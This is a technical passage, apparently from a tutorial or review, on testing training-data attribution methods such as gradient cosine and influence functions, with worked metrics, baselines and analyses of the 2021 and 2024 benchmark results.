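Adding a single point to a dataset can hide its clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. They then added one point at the mean of the data. In so many dimensions, that point was closer to most of the others than they were to each other, so it became their nearest neighbour, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. Adding 220 such points to a dataset of 2,225 BBC news articles could also halve the separation between topics in the plot. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but adding several still changed the shape of its clusters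 considerably.

Bergam and colleagues chose these points to damage the plot. Ordinary activations could have a milder version of the problem if a few examples lie near the centre of a superclass, close to many others. A blurred plot is therefore a reason to measure how well the subclasses separate, and isn't enough to conclude that the network has ignored them.

Plots can also make unusual examples look ordinary. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot place any point extremely far from the rest. In a sample of financial records, it mixed fraudulent users with normal ones, while PCA kept them mostly apart. UMAP gives every point at least one link of full weight, so it also tends to pull isolated points towards the others. A t-SNE or UMAP plot is therefore a poor way to find training examples with extreme activations, which can dominate dot-product scores.

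### Joining layers of different sizes

When a tester joins several layers, the squared distance between two examples is the sum of the squared distances in each layer:

$$\lVert h^{\text{all}}(z) - h^{\text{all}}(z') \rVert^2 = \sum_l \lVert h^l(z) - h^l(z') \rVert^2.$$

Layers with many numbers or large activations therefore affect the plot more. The small convolutional network of Hanawa and colleagues has six convolutional layers with 16 channels each, with a pooling step after every two. If padding keeps the picture the same size and each pooling step halves its width and height, a CIFAR-10 photograph produces 16,384 numbers in each of the first two layers, 4,096 in each of the next two, 1,024 in each of the last two, and 16 in the last hidden layer, after the final averaging. The first two layers would supply 76% of the 43,024 numbers, and the last hidden layer 0.04%. If all activations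 varied by similar amounts, the last hidden layer would have almost no effect on the plot.

Hanawa and colleagues mention no rescaling. One remedy is to divide each layer by its overall spread,

$$\tilde h^l = \frac{h^l}{s_l}, \qquad s_l^2 = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h^l_i - \bar h^l \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar h^l$ is the layer's mean over the training examples. Every layer then contributes equally to the average squared distance. If two examples differ by 24 in a layer with a spread of 12, and by 1 in a layer with a spread of 0.5, both differences become 2.

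However, rescaling also changes which examples are nearest. If the attribution method compares unscaled activations, the main check should too, because it is meant to test whether subclasses are separated in the activations that method uses. Repeating the check with rescaled activations, or on each layer separately, can then show whether a large early layer is obscuring separation in other layers.

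### Four measurements in the original space

The following measurements use the activations themselves, so they avoid UMAP's distortions. The tester should compute them within each superclass, because the easy separation between A and B would otherwise inflate the results.

The same small example illustrates all four. Suppose a superclass contains three photographs of cats and three of trucks, and the network represents each photograph by a single number. The cats have the values 1, 2 and 4, and the trucks have 5, 8 and 9.

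#### Nearest-neighbour agreement

For each training example $i$, find the nearest other example $\text{nn}(i)$ in the same superclass and check whether it has the same subclass:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, s(\text{nn}(i)) = s(i) \,\big].$$

$N$ is the number of training examples in the superclass, and the bracket is 1 if the subclasses match and 0 otherwise. In the example, the cat at 4 and the truck at 5 are each other's nearest neighbours, so both fail. The other four pass, so the agreement is 0.67. Picking each photograph's neighbour at random from the other five would give 0.40 on average.

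Neighbour agreement is the measurement closest to the identical-subclass test. If a tester starts from test examples and ranks the whole training set, it is the same as the success rate of distance over hidden representations. The 2021 success rates for hidden-layer distance and cosine can therefore also be used to measure separation, as in the comparison of AGNews and CIFAR-10 above. But the check is nearly circular for those two methods. If last-layer cosine fails the test, low neighbour agreement by last-layer cosine repeats the result without explaining it. A different measurement is needed to show whether the hidden representations contained the subclass information.

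#### A linear probe

A probe is a simple classifier that a tester trains on a network's activations, leaving the network unchanged. A linear probe predicts the subclass

$$\hat s(h) = \arg\max_s \big( \langle w_s, h \rangle + b_s \big),$$

where the tester fits the weights $w_s$ and $b_s$ using the hidden subclass labels. With one activation, the probe amounts to a cut-off. A cut-off of 4.5 puts all cats on one side and all trucks on the other, for an accuracy of 1.00, even though neighbour agreement was only 0.67.

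A probe must be tested on examples it did not train on, because with 43,024 activations per example and only 5,000 examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. The tester can split the network's training examples, where collapse is most likely, into two halves, train the probe on one and measure its accuracy on the other. Rescaling each activation to a standard spread within the superclass also helps the probe use small differences.

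High probe accuracy with low neighbour agreement means that the activations encode the subclass along some direction, but other variation, such as lighting or background, dominates the distances between them. A low success rate for a distance-based method then reflects how it compares activations, since the network has kept the subclass information. In a ResNet-50 trained on randomly grouped subclasses, Nguyen and Kornblith found that probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, while cluster quality rose and fell from one layer to the next. The layers with the best probe accuracy did not always have the best clusters.

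#### Silhouette score

The silhouette score measures how large the gaps between subclasses are. For example $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its subclass, and let $b(i)$ be its average distance to the members of the closest other subclass. Its score is

$$S(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}},$$

and the result for a superclass is the average over its examples. Scores range from −1 to 1. Values near zero mean that there is hardly any gap, and negative values mean that subclasses overlap.

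The cat at 1 has an average distance of 2 to the other cats and 6.33 to the trucks, so it scores 0.68. The truck at 5 has an average distance of 3.5 to the other trucks but 2.67 to the cats, so it scores −0.24. The average score over all six photographs is 0.45.

The success rate can be high even when the silhouette score is low. In the earlier example of shifted distances, the score falls from 0.67 to 0.04, but every nearest neighbour still belongs to the right subclass. The silhouette score is therefore more useful for checking whether a gap in a plot is as wide as it looks than for deciding whether the test is fair.

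#### Agreement between clusters and subclasses

A tester can also cluster the activations without using the subclass labels, then compare the clusters with the subclasses. Nguyen and Kornblith used Ward's method, which starts with every example in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. Unlike k-means, it gives the same result every time. They got better clusters when they first scaled every vector to length one.

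When asked for two clusters, Ward's method puts 1, 2, 4 and 5 in one and 8 and 9 in the other. Five of the six photographs belong to the most common subclass in their cluster, so purity is 0.83. Purity tends to overstate separation because it isn't corrected for chance, and it reaches 1 if every example has its own cluster.

The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance by counting pairs. Let $T$ be the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a subclass, $P$ the number that share a cluster, $Q$ the number that share a subclass, and $M$ the number of all pairs. Then

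$$\text{ARI} = \frac{T - PQ/M}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q) - PQ/M}.$$

In the example, $T = 4$, $P = 7$, $Q = 6$ and $M = 15$, which gives $(4 - 2.8)/(6.5 - 2.8)$, or 0.32. The index is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated groupings. Adjusted mutual information, which Nguyen and Kornblith used, makes a similar correction but measures how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the subclass.

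A low value can mean that the clusters reflect something other than subclass, such as background colour. Nguyen and Kornblith therefore also allowed up to ten times as many clusters as subclasses, so that one subclass could occupy several clusters.

| Measurement | Six photographs | No separation | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour agreement | 0.67 | 0.40 | Whether a ranking by distance can find the subclass |
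| Linear probe accuracy | 1.00 | 0.50 | Whether the subclass is present in any direction |
| Silhouette score | 0.45 | About 0 | How wide the gaps are |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.32 | About 0 | Whether subclasses are the main groups in the activations |

The same six photographs look perfectly separated on one metric and poorly separated on another, so a score means little without the metric's name and a baseline.

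### Raw inputs and an untrained network

Subclasses can be separate before the network learns anything, as the MNIST digits largely are. The tester should therefore repeat each measurement on the raw inputs and on an untrained network with the same architecture. Only separation beyond that found in both controls is evidence that training separated the subclasses.

On TREC, cosine similarity found the right subclass less often in the joined layers than in the raw inputs, even though the plot showed fairly clear clusters. Training had changed the representation a good deal but had not made the subclasses easier to find. The all-layer rankings had a correlation of only 0.26 with those of an untrained network. On Segment, that correlation was 0.77 and the raw inputs did almost as well as the joined layers, so most of the separation was probably already in the data.

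Hanawa and colleagues used untrained networks only to compare rankings. A low correlation between the rankings shows that training changed the order of the training examples, but not whether the new order groups subclasses better. Measuring neighbour agreement or probe accuracy in the untrained network as well is a more direct control.

A third control uses the trained network but shuffles the subclass labels within each superclass. Repeating the measurement on, say, 100 shuffles gives the range of values to expect by chance and accounts for unequal subclass sizes.

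### Information present and information used

A network can represent a difference between cats and trucks without using it in its prediction. Suppose the last hidden layer has two activations, and the network chooses superclass A when the first is positive. Every cat has the activations $(2, 1)$ and every truck has $(2, -1)$. All the measurements would show perfect separation, because the second activation identifies the subclass. But the output layer does not use that activation, so setting it to zero would not change any prediction.

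A probe cannot detect this, because the tester chooses its weights independently of the network's output. To find out whether a network uses the difference, a tester has to change the activations and observe the result. Let $u$ be a vector of length one that points along the direction separating cats from trucks. Replacing $h$ with

$$h' = h - \langle u,\, h - \bar h \rangle\, u$$

gives every photograph the same average value in that direction. The tester then runs the rest of the network on $h'$. If many more predictions change than after the same edit in a random direction, the network probably uses something in that direction.

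Unchanged predictions do not prove that the network never uses the difference, because the same difference may exist in other directions. Predictions may also change only because the edit produces activations that the network never encounters in normal use. The result also depends on the layer, because a network trained on random groups may use separate features for cats and trucks in its early layers but need only the superclass by the last one.

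Information that the prediction ignores can still affect an attribution score. In the example with two activations, a training step on a cat changes the output weights by a multiple of $(2, 1)$. This raises the output for another cat in proportion to $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$, but for a truck in proportion to only $2 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 = 3$. The gradient dot product would therefore rank the training cat above the truck, even though the current prediction treats them identically. The dot product correctly estimates the effect of another training step, but it doesn't explain what the network used to make the current prediction.

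Separation therefore shows that a method based on activations could find the right subclass in the identical-subclass test, but not that every faithful method should find it, because the prediction may rely on features that cats and trucks share.

### Checklist

1. Choose the layers, scaling and distance measure to match the attribution method.
2. Save the activations of the training examples in the trained network and in an untrained copy, and keep the raw inputs.
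3. Within each superclass, measure nearest-neighbour agreement and compare it with 100 shuffles of the subclass labels.
4. Train a linear probe on half of the examples and measure its accuracy on the other half.
5. Compute the silhouette score and the adjusted Rand index.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on the raw inputs and the untrained network.
7. Plot each superclass with UMAP from a spectral start, using several random seeds and small changes to the data.
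8. List the pairs of subclasses that the network confuses, because an average can hide them.
9. If the distinction has to matter to the prediction, remove the separating direction and count the predictions that change.
10. Repeat the check for every trained model and every split into superclasses, before looking at any success rates.

Shuffling the labels gives an objective chance level, but with thousands of examples even trivial separation will exceed it, so the tester has to decide how far above chance is enough. One reasonable rule is to require neighbour agreement or probe accuracy at least halfway between the superclass-only baseline and 1, a threshold of 0.60 for two groups of five CIFAR-10 classes. The tester also has to choose the required margin over the raw inputs, the number of clusters and when a plot counts as clear. It helps to fix these choices in advance and to report the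 measurements along with the verdict, so that readers can apply a stricter standard if they prefer one.

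## How to read low scores and compare methods

A success rate on the identical-subclass test depends on the baseline, the network and the attribution method. In the 2021 experiments, gradient cosine scored 0.97 with a small convolutional network on MNIST, but only 0.43 with the same architecture on CIFAR-10.

### The 2021 subclass results

The table compares the rates Hanawa and colleagues measured for the gradient scores with two baselines: picking any training example at random, and picking one at random from the correct superclass. Both baselines assume subclasses of equal size.

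| Dataset and network | Random baseline | Superclass-only baseline | Gradient cosine | Gradient dot product | Influence function | Relative influence | Fisher kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
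| TREC, Bi-LSTM | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| AGNews, Bi-LSTM | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Vehicle, fully connected network | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Segment, fully connected network | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.16 |

The AGNews row shows why both baselines matter. The gradient dot product's rate of 0.50 is no better than picking a random article with the right label, and the influence function's rate of 0.25 is no better than picking a random article regardless of label.

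The success rate is $a \times b$, where $a$ is the share of top-scored examples with the correct superclass and $b$ is the share of those that also have the correct subclass. A rate of 0.25 on AGNews could come from $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.5$, meaning the method fails to separate even the labels. It could also come from $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, meaning the method finds the right label but tends to return the wrong topic. Reporting $a$ alongside the success rate distinguishes these cases.

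Different baselines also make it hard to compare datasets. One remedy is to calculate how far a success rate $s$ has moved from the superclass-only baseline $s_0$ towards a perfect score:

$$\frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

For gradient cosine, this gives 0.96 on MNIST, 0.72 on TREC, 0.30 on AGNews and 0.29 on CIFAR-10 with the small network. The AGNews rate of 0.65 is therefore about as good as the CIFAR-10 rate of 0.43.

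#### Separating the method from the model

AGNews and CIFAR-10 had lower rescaled scores than MNIST and TREC. Their cluster plots were also vague, while MNIST and TREC had fairly clear clusters. The low scores could mean that gradient cosine misses distinctions the networks have made, or that the networks made few distinctions. These results alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

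Comparing several methods on the same network can help explain a low score. The best rate any method achieves gives a lower bound on the subclass information available, and if that rate is far above the rate for raw inputs, much of the information must come from the network. With MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, cosine similarity over all hidden layers reached 0.71, compared with 0.29 for raw pixels. Gradient cosine's rate of 0.54 on the same network therefore partly reflects a weakness of the method.

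The AGNews result is harder to interpret because none of the fourteen scores beat gradient cosine's 0.65 on the Bi-LSTM. Relative influence reached 0.80 with logistic regression on word counts, so the articles contain enough information for a higher rate. But the Bi-LSTM is a different model and may have discarded some of that information.

#### How far gradient cosine leads

Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine, which has the highest average success rate on the identical-subclass test, 0.753. All-layer cosine is next at 0.738, but its average covers only the seven neural networks, while gradient cosine's covers thirteen combinations of dataset and model. On those seven networks, all-layer cosine scores higher, averaging 0.74 to gradient cosine's 0.72.

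Gradient cosine has the highest rate of the fourteen scores in only five of the thirteen combinations, and four of those five use logistic regression. Relative influence beats it on the vehicle data with both models, and a plain comparison of raw inputs beats it on TREC with the Bi-LSTM, 0.82 to 0.81.

The argument for gradient cosine is therefore its consistency across all three tests. Its subclass score is never more than 0.17 below the best, it almost always passes the identical-class test, and its rankings change completely when the network's weights are random. All-layer cosine fails this last test on MNIST and Segment.

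### Why dot products return outliers

The gradient dot product, the influence function and the Fisher kernel all did poorly in 2021, and Hanawa and colleagues trace this largely to one cause. Each score can be written as a dot product $\langle \phi(z), \phi(z') \rangle$, where $\phi(z)$ is $g_z$ for the gradient dot product, $H^{-1/2} g_z$ for the influence function and $I^{-1/2} g_z$ for the Fisher kernel. A dot product is the product of both lengths and the cosine:

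$$\langle \phi(z), \phi(z') \rangle = \lVert \phi(z) \rVert \, \lVert \phi(z') \rVert \cos(\phi(z), \phi(z')).$$

The length of the test example's vector is the same for every training example, so it does not affect the ranking. Let $i$ be a training example that would pass the test and $j$ one that would fail it, and let $c_i$ and $c_j$ be their cosines with the test example. The method ranks $j$ above $i$ whenever

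$$\lVert \phi_j \rVert \, c_j > \lVert \phi_i \rVert \, c_i.$$

Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, this is certain to happen if

$$\lVert \phi_j \rVert \, c_j > \lVert \phi_i \rVert.$$

Suppose the test example is a photograph of a cat and its vector has length 1. A training cat whose vector has length 1 and cosine 0.9 with the test vector scores 0.9. A training truck whose vector has length 20 and cosine 0.1 scores 2, so the method returns the truck. A training cat with a vector of length 1 would score only 1 even if that vector pointed in the same direction as the test vector.

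If the cat's vector has a length of 1, the truck also outranks the cat for any other test example whose cosine with the truck is above 0.05. A single outlier can therefore rank first for a large share of the test set.

#### Where the long gradients come from

Examples with long gradients are often ones the model fits badly. In logistic regression, the gradient's length is the residual's length times the input's length. With two superclasses, the residual's length is $\sqrt{2}\,(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the example's label. This is about 0.014 when $p = 0.99$ and 1.40 when $p = 0.01$. If the inputs have similar lengths, the badly fitted example's gradient is about a hundred times longer, so a length ratio of 20 is not unusual.

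The influence function can make the contrast stronger, because the inverse Hessian stretches gradients in directions where the average loss is nearly flat.

#### Outliers in the 2021 experiment

For the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Hanawa and colleagues compared the vector lengths of all training photographs with those of the photographs ranked first in the identical-class test. Very long vectors were rare, but the influence function, the Fisher kernel and the gradient dot product ranked only photographs with such vectors first. Some photographs came first for many test images regardless of class. Gradient cosine did not have this problem.

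The AGNews examples show the same pattern. For a headline about John Kerry's lead in a California poll, the influence function returned a story about a Greek judoka's death, which it also returned for the headline about hiring at IBM. Gradient cosine returned a Reuters poll on Bush and Kerry. The dot product of raw inputs returned the same long headline about a Canadian war hero for three of the four printed test headlines, probably because a longer headline has a longer vector.

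#### Why outliers can produce a baseline score

A method that always returns the same few outliers can have the same success rate as random picking. If it ranks the same training example first for every test example, it passes only on test examples from that training example's subclass. With $K$ subclasses of equal size, that is $1/K$ of the test examples, which is also the random baseline.

Suppose instead that the method returns one fixed outlier for every test example in superclass A and another for every one in B. Each outlier is correct for one subclass, so the success rate is $2/K$, the same as the superclass-only baseline. The gradient dot product's rates of 0.20 with MobileNetV2 and 0.50 on AGNews fit this pattern.

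A tester can check for outliers by counting how many different training examples the method ranks first across the test set. Picking one of 5,000 training examples at random for each of 500 test examples would give about 476 different ones. If the method returns only five or ten, its baseline score comes from outliers.

### Repairing the scores

Hanawa and colleagues tried two fixes that keep the vectors $\phi(z)$ but replace the dot product. The first is cosine similarity, which removes the effect of vector length. It turns the gradient dot product into gradient cosine and the influence function into relative influence. With it, the training cat in the example above scores 0.9 and the truck 0.1.

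The other repair is distance. The negative squared distance can be written as

$$-\lVert \phi(z) - \phi(z') \rVert^2 = 2\langle \phi(z), \phi(z') \rangle - \lVert \phi(z') \rVert^2 - \lVert \phi(z) \rVert^2,$$

so it contains the dot product along with a penalty for length. The training cat scores $1.8 - 1 - 1 = -0.2$, while the truck scores $4 - 400 - 1 = -397$ and drops far down the ranking.

The penalty can also cause errors. A cat whose gradient has length 2 and cosine 0.7 scores −2.2, while a truck whose gradient has length 0.01 and cosine 0 scores about −1. Distance ranks the truck higher even though its gradient is orthogonal to the test photograph's. Examples that the model fits very well have short gradients, so distance can rank them highly whatever they show.

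The table gives average success rates before and after each repair. The first two rows of vectors cover twelve combinations of dataset and model, and the last row covers thirteen.

| Vector | Test | Dot product | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, $H^{-1/2} g$ | Class | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| | Subclass | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Fisher kernel, $I^{-1/2} g$ | Class | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
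| | Subclass | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Gradient, $g$ | Class | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| | Subclass | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Both repairs help a lot on average, and cosine helps more than distance in every row. The Fisher kernel improves most, and its cosine version nearly matches gradient cosine on both tests.

#### Where the repair fails

On CIFAR-10 with the small network, cosine raised the influence function's success rate on the identical-class test only from 0.10 to 0.12, and distance raised it to 0.14. On the same network, cosine raised the Fisher kernel's rate from 0.20 to 0.93. Long gradients therefore cannot be the only problem with the influence function.

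In logistic regression, the Hessian equals the Fisher information matrix if the Fisher matrix averages over the labels that the model predicts. The influence function and the Fisher kernel should then give the same ranking. On CIFAR-10, however, the cosine version of the influence function had a success rate of 0.13 on the identical-class test, while that of the Fisher kernel had 0.99. This suggests that the gap comes from how the matrices were calculated.

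The size of the matrix is probably not the only cause. The logistic regression for the Vehicle subclass test has just 38 parameters, so an exact calculation is easy, but the cosine versions still differed, at 0.91 and 0.67. Some software estimates the Fisher matrix from the actual training labels, which gives a different matrix. The Hessian of this model also has no ordinary inverse, because adding the same numbers to the weights of every class leaves the predictions unchanged. Software usually fixes this by adding a small constant to the diagonal, and the choice of constant can change the ranking. These 2021 rates therefore depend on the particular implementations as well as the methods.

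#### Limiting the weight of outliers

DualDA, which Yolcu and colleagues proposed later, limits the effect of badly fitted examples in another way. Its support vector machine gives each training example a coefficient no larger than a constant $C$, so a badly misclassified example gets no more weight than a slightly misclassified one. Long representations can still raise the score because DualDA does not divide by their length.

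The choice of $C$ affects the subclass results. A high value gives weight to only a few training examples, so the method may have no good match for some test examples. A very low value gives almost every example about the same weight, and DualDA then approaches a dot product of last-layer representations restricted to the correct label. Over the range that Yolcu and colleagues tried, less sparse settings raised the subclass score from 0.72 to 0.96 on MNIST and from 0.45 to 0.70 on Animals with Attributes 2, but hardly changed it on CIFAR-10.

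### Scoring the top ten

A user who sees several training examples may expect all of them to match. The top-ten versions of both tests require this, so a single mismatch among the top ten examples counts as a failure. The table gives gradient cosine's success rates with both kinds of scoring.

| Dataset and network | Class, top one | Class, top ten | Subclass, top one | Subclass, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
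| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| TREC, Bi-LSTM | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| AGNews, Bi-LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Segment, fully connected network | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

With the small network on CIFAR-10, requiring all ten examples to match instead of one lowers the class rate only from 0.99 to 0.92, but lowers the subclass rate from 0.43 to 0.01. Much of this difference would be expected from requiring ten matches. If each example matched independently with probability $p$, all ten would match with probability $p^{10}$, which is 0.90 for $p = 0.99$ but only 0.0002 for $p = 0.43$. The measured subclass rate of 0.01 is well above 0.0002, probably because most near neighbours of some easy test photographs match.

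Top-ten scoring is most useful for comparing methods that do well on the top example. Gradient cosine has a top-one rate of 0.81 on both TREC and Segment, but its top-ten rate is 0.37 on TREC and 0.52 on Segment. When the top-one rate is around 0.5 or lower, almost every method scores near zero on the top ten, so differences between methods disappear.

A method that returns outliers can also score deceptively well. On the Vehicle data with the fully connected network, the gradient dot product had a top-ten subclass rate of 0.39, while gradient cosine had 0.16. On the top example alone, gradient cosine led by 0.82 to 0.47. The dot product may have done better on the top ten because it returned nearly the same ten outliers for every test example in a superclass. If those ten shared a subclass, the method would pass on every test example from that subclass, and its rate could reach the superclass-only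 baseline of 0.50. The top-ten Vehicle results also have a standard deviation of 0.00 for every method, although the top-one rates varied considerably between repeats, so the top-ten results may come from a single run.

A less strict option is to report the average share of matches among the top $k$ examples, as Yolcu and colleagues do for the top five. A test example with three matches out of five scores 0.6. The baselines are the same as for the top example alone, and the score does not drop sharply as $k$ grows.

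### Why studies disagree

On the CIFAR-10 identical-class test, the influence function had a success rate of 0.10 in the 2021 study but 0.835 in *DualView*, the 2024 paper that Yolcu and colleagues later expanded into *DualXDA*. The two studies used different networks and calculated influence from different parts of them. The 2021 study used a network with about 12,000 parameters and calculated influence from the gradients of all of them. *DualView* used a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, and calculated influence from the final layer only.

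Using only the final layer may help the influence function in two ways. If the other layers stay fixed, the loss is convex in the final layer's weights, so the calculation comes closer to meeting the assumptions behind it. The final layer's gradient also contains the residual, which largely reveals the label.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because *DualView* also used only the final layer on MNIST, and there the influence function scored 0.107 on classes and 0.096 on subclasses, about the same as picking at random. Training settings might account for the difference. In the later paper, Yolcu and colleagues mention weight decay only for the CIFAR-10 network. Weight decay penalizes large weights, which adds a constant to the Hessian's diagonal and so limits how far the inverse can stretch a gradient. It also makes the network's predictions less likely to become so confident that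 most residuals shrink to almost zero. If the 2024 networks had the same settings, training the MNIST network with weight decay would be a simple test of this explanation.

In *DualView*, the influence function has a subclass rate of 0.480 on CIFAR-10. If the ten classes were grouped into two superclasses of five, the superclass-only baseline would be 0.20, and the influence function would be far above it. If they were instead grouped into pairs, as Yolcu and colleagues did with dissimilar classes in the later paper, the baseline would be 0.50, and the influence function would have found nothing beyond the superclass label.

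#### What changed in the later version

*DualXDA* changes the comparison by adding Animals with Attributes 2, measuring the average share of matches in the top five examples rather than whether the top example matches, and testing three approximations of the influence function instead of treating it as one method. Its scores are therefore not a direct update to the 0.835.

The three approximations handle the inverse Hessian differently. LiSSA estimates the result step by step for each test example, Arnoldi keeps only the directions with the largest eigenvalues, and EK-FAC approximates the matrix in blocks that are easier to invert. On the identical-class test with the animal photographs, scores were generally below 0.2. Yolcu and colleagues list Arnoldi among the exceptions, but not LiSSA or EK-FAC. A low score for one approximation is therefore weak evidence against the others.

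Even an approximation can be slow. LiSSA, restricted to the final layer, took 35 minutes per animal photograph, or almost seven weeks for 2,000. The final published version of *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (Yolcu et al., 2025) says that people resort to approximations that may not capture how the model reaches its predictions because of the heavy computation required.

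Compressing gradients can also lower a score. Yolcu and colleagues used random projection to reduce each gradient to 128 numbers for gradient cosine, the gradient dot product and TracIn. For two unrelated gradients, the estimated cosine then has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{128}$, or 0.09. Among tens of thousands of training photographs, a few will be off by four standard errors, so an irrelevant photograph can appear to have a cosine of 0.35. With 4,096 numbers, the size that Tailor and colleagues used, the standard error is 0.016. Projection noise, like rounding, may therefore be one reason gradient cosine did poorly on the animal photographs.

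### Comparing two methods

A fair comparison uses the same trained networks, superclass splits and test examples for every method. It also allows a more precise calculation, because the methods face the same easy and hard cases. Let $u$ be the number of test examples on which only the first method passes, and $v$ the number on which only the second passes. The difference between their success rates is $(u - v)/n$, with a standard error of about

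$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{u + v - \frac{(u-v)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose two methods have rates of 0.50 and 0.43 on 500 test examples, with $u = 75$ and $v = 40$. The difference is 0.07 and its standard error is about 0.021. Treating the two rates as independent would give a standard error of 0.031 and make the difference look much less certain. Both standard errors account only for the choice of test examples, so the tester should also check whether the difference has the same sign across new networks and splits.

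A comparison can also favor a method whose settings were tuned more than the others'. Yolcu and colleagues rank DualDA among the top three methods on most of their measures when they choose the best value of $C$ for each measure, but they ran most of the other methods with fixed or recommended settings. Choosing every method's settings on a separate set of examples would remove this advantage.

### What to check after a low score

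The following order starts with checks that need little or no extra computation and leaves the expensive ones for last.

1. **Baseline.** Calculate both baselines from the actual class sizes, and measure how often the top-scored example has the correct superclass. For the identical-class test, only the random baseline applies. If the rate is well above the relevant baseline, the score may be low only because the task is hard. If the method often returns the wrong superclass, check the sign of the score and the label used for the test example before going further.

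2. **Model separation.** For the subclass test, check whether the network keeps the subclasses apart in the layers that the method uses. Also look at the best rate that any other method achieved on the same network. If there is little separation and every method does poorly, the result says little about any of them. A new split into superclasses or an earlier saved model may give a more useful test.

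3. **Gradient lengths.** Count the different training examples that come first, and compare their vector lengths with those of the whole training set. If a few long vectors dominate, calculate the cosine version of the score. A large improvement shows that length was a major cause.

4. **Layer choice.** Score the layers separately. With two superclasses, gradient cosine on the output layer's weights gives essentially the same ranking as last-layer cosine. On MobileNetV2, using only those weights would therefore have given a success rate of about 0.32 instead of 0.54. If the earlier layers do much better, the method has been looking in the wrong place.

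5. **Approximation error.** Repeat the calculation with more random projections, more iterations or a different constant on the Hessian's diagonal, and see whether the same training examples come first. It also helps to run the code on a logistic regression small enough for an exact calculation. If the two rankings differ there, the low score may belong to the approximation and not to the method it stands for.

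## What a pass does and does not show

A method that passes both tests may not have found the training examples that the model relied on. In the 2021 experiments, cosine similarity between raw inputs, which does not use the model, had a success rate of 0.95 on the identical-subclass test for the small convolutional network on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 its rate was only 0.31, against a superclass-only baseline of 0.20. Averaged over the seven neural networks, raw-input cosine and last-layer cosine both scored about 0.64, so using the network's last hidden layer gave no advantage over using the raw inputs.

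A method that uses the model can also pass without using anything the model learned. Gradient cosine can pass the identical-class test because the residuals contain label information, which is there before any training. An untrained softmax regression with three classes gives each class a probability of about 1/3, so the residuals of two examples labelled "cat" have a cosine of about 1, and those of a "cat" and a "dog" about −0.5. If the inputs are never negative, gradient cosine will return a training example with whatever label the untrained model predicts, so it would pass the test almost every time.

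### The model randomization test

The model randomization test, which compares the rankings from the trained model and a randomly initialised one, catches scores that do not depend on the model. Hanawa and colleagues measured the agreement between the two rankings by Spearman correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of training example $i$, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It is exactly 1 for raw-input scores because the weights don't affect them. For gradient cosine, the correlation was between −0.07 and 0.04 on all thirteen combinations of dataset and model.

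All-layer cosine came second on the identical-subclass test, with an average of 0.738, but failed the randomization test, with correlations of 0.78 on MNIST and 0.77 on Segment. The paper's text names MNIST and Vehicle as the failures, but its table gives about zero for Vehicle. Last-layer cosine was counted as a pass despite a correlation of 0.60 on Segment. The paper highlights correlations within 0.088 of zero in its tables, but its verdicts seem to depend on whether any dataset exceeds 0.7. If the narrower range were applied to every dataset, last-layer cosine would fail too.

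#### Passing all three tests with the wrong example

The randomization test uses the whole ranking, while the class tests use only the top-scored example. Suppose a method puts the training image with the most similar pixels first and ranks the other 5,499 MNIST images by gradient cosine. Moving one image hardly changes the rank correlation, so the method passes the randomization test. It also has the same 0.95 success rate as raw-input cosine on the subclass test, even though the model does not affect which image ranks first. Counting how often the trained and random networks return the same top-scored example would detect this problem.

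The label used for the test example can also distort the result. If each network uses its own predicted class, a loss-gradient score may reorder the training examples because the two predictions differ. This probably happened in the 2021 experiments. With a fixed label, the residuals would make the two rankings for logistic regression agree noticeably, but the reported correlations are near zero. Using the trained network's prediction as the label for both networks would show how much of the change comes from the weights.

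#### What its critics found

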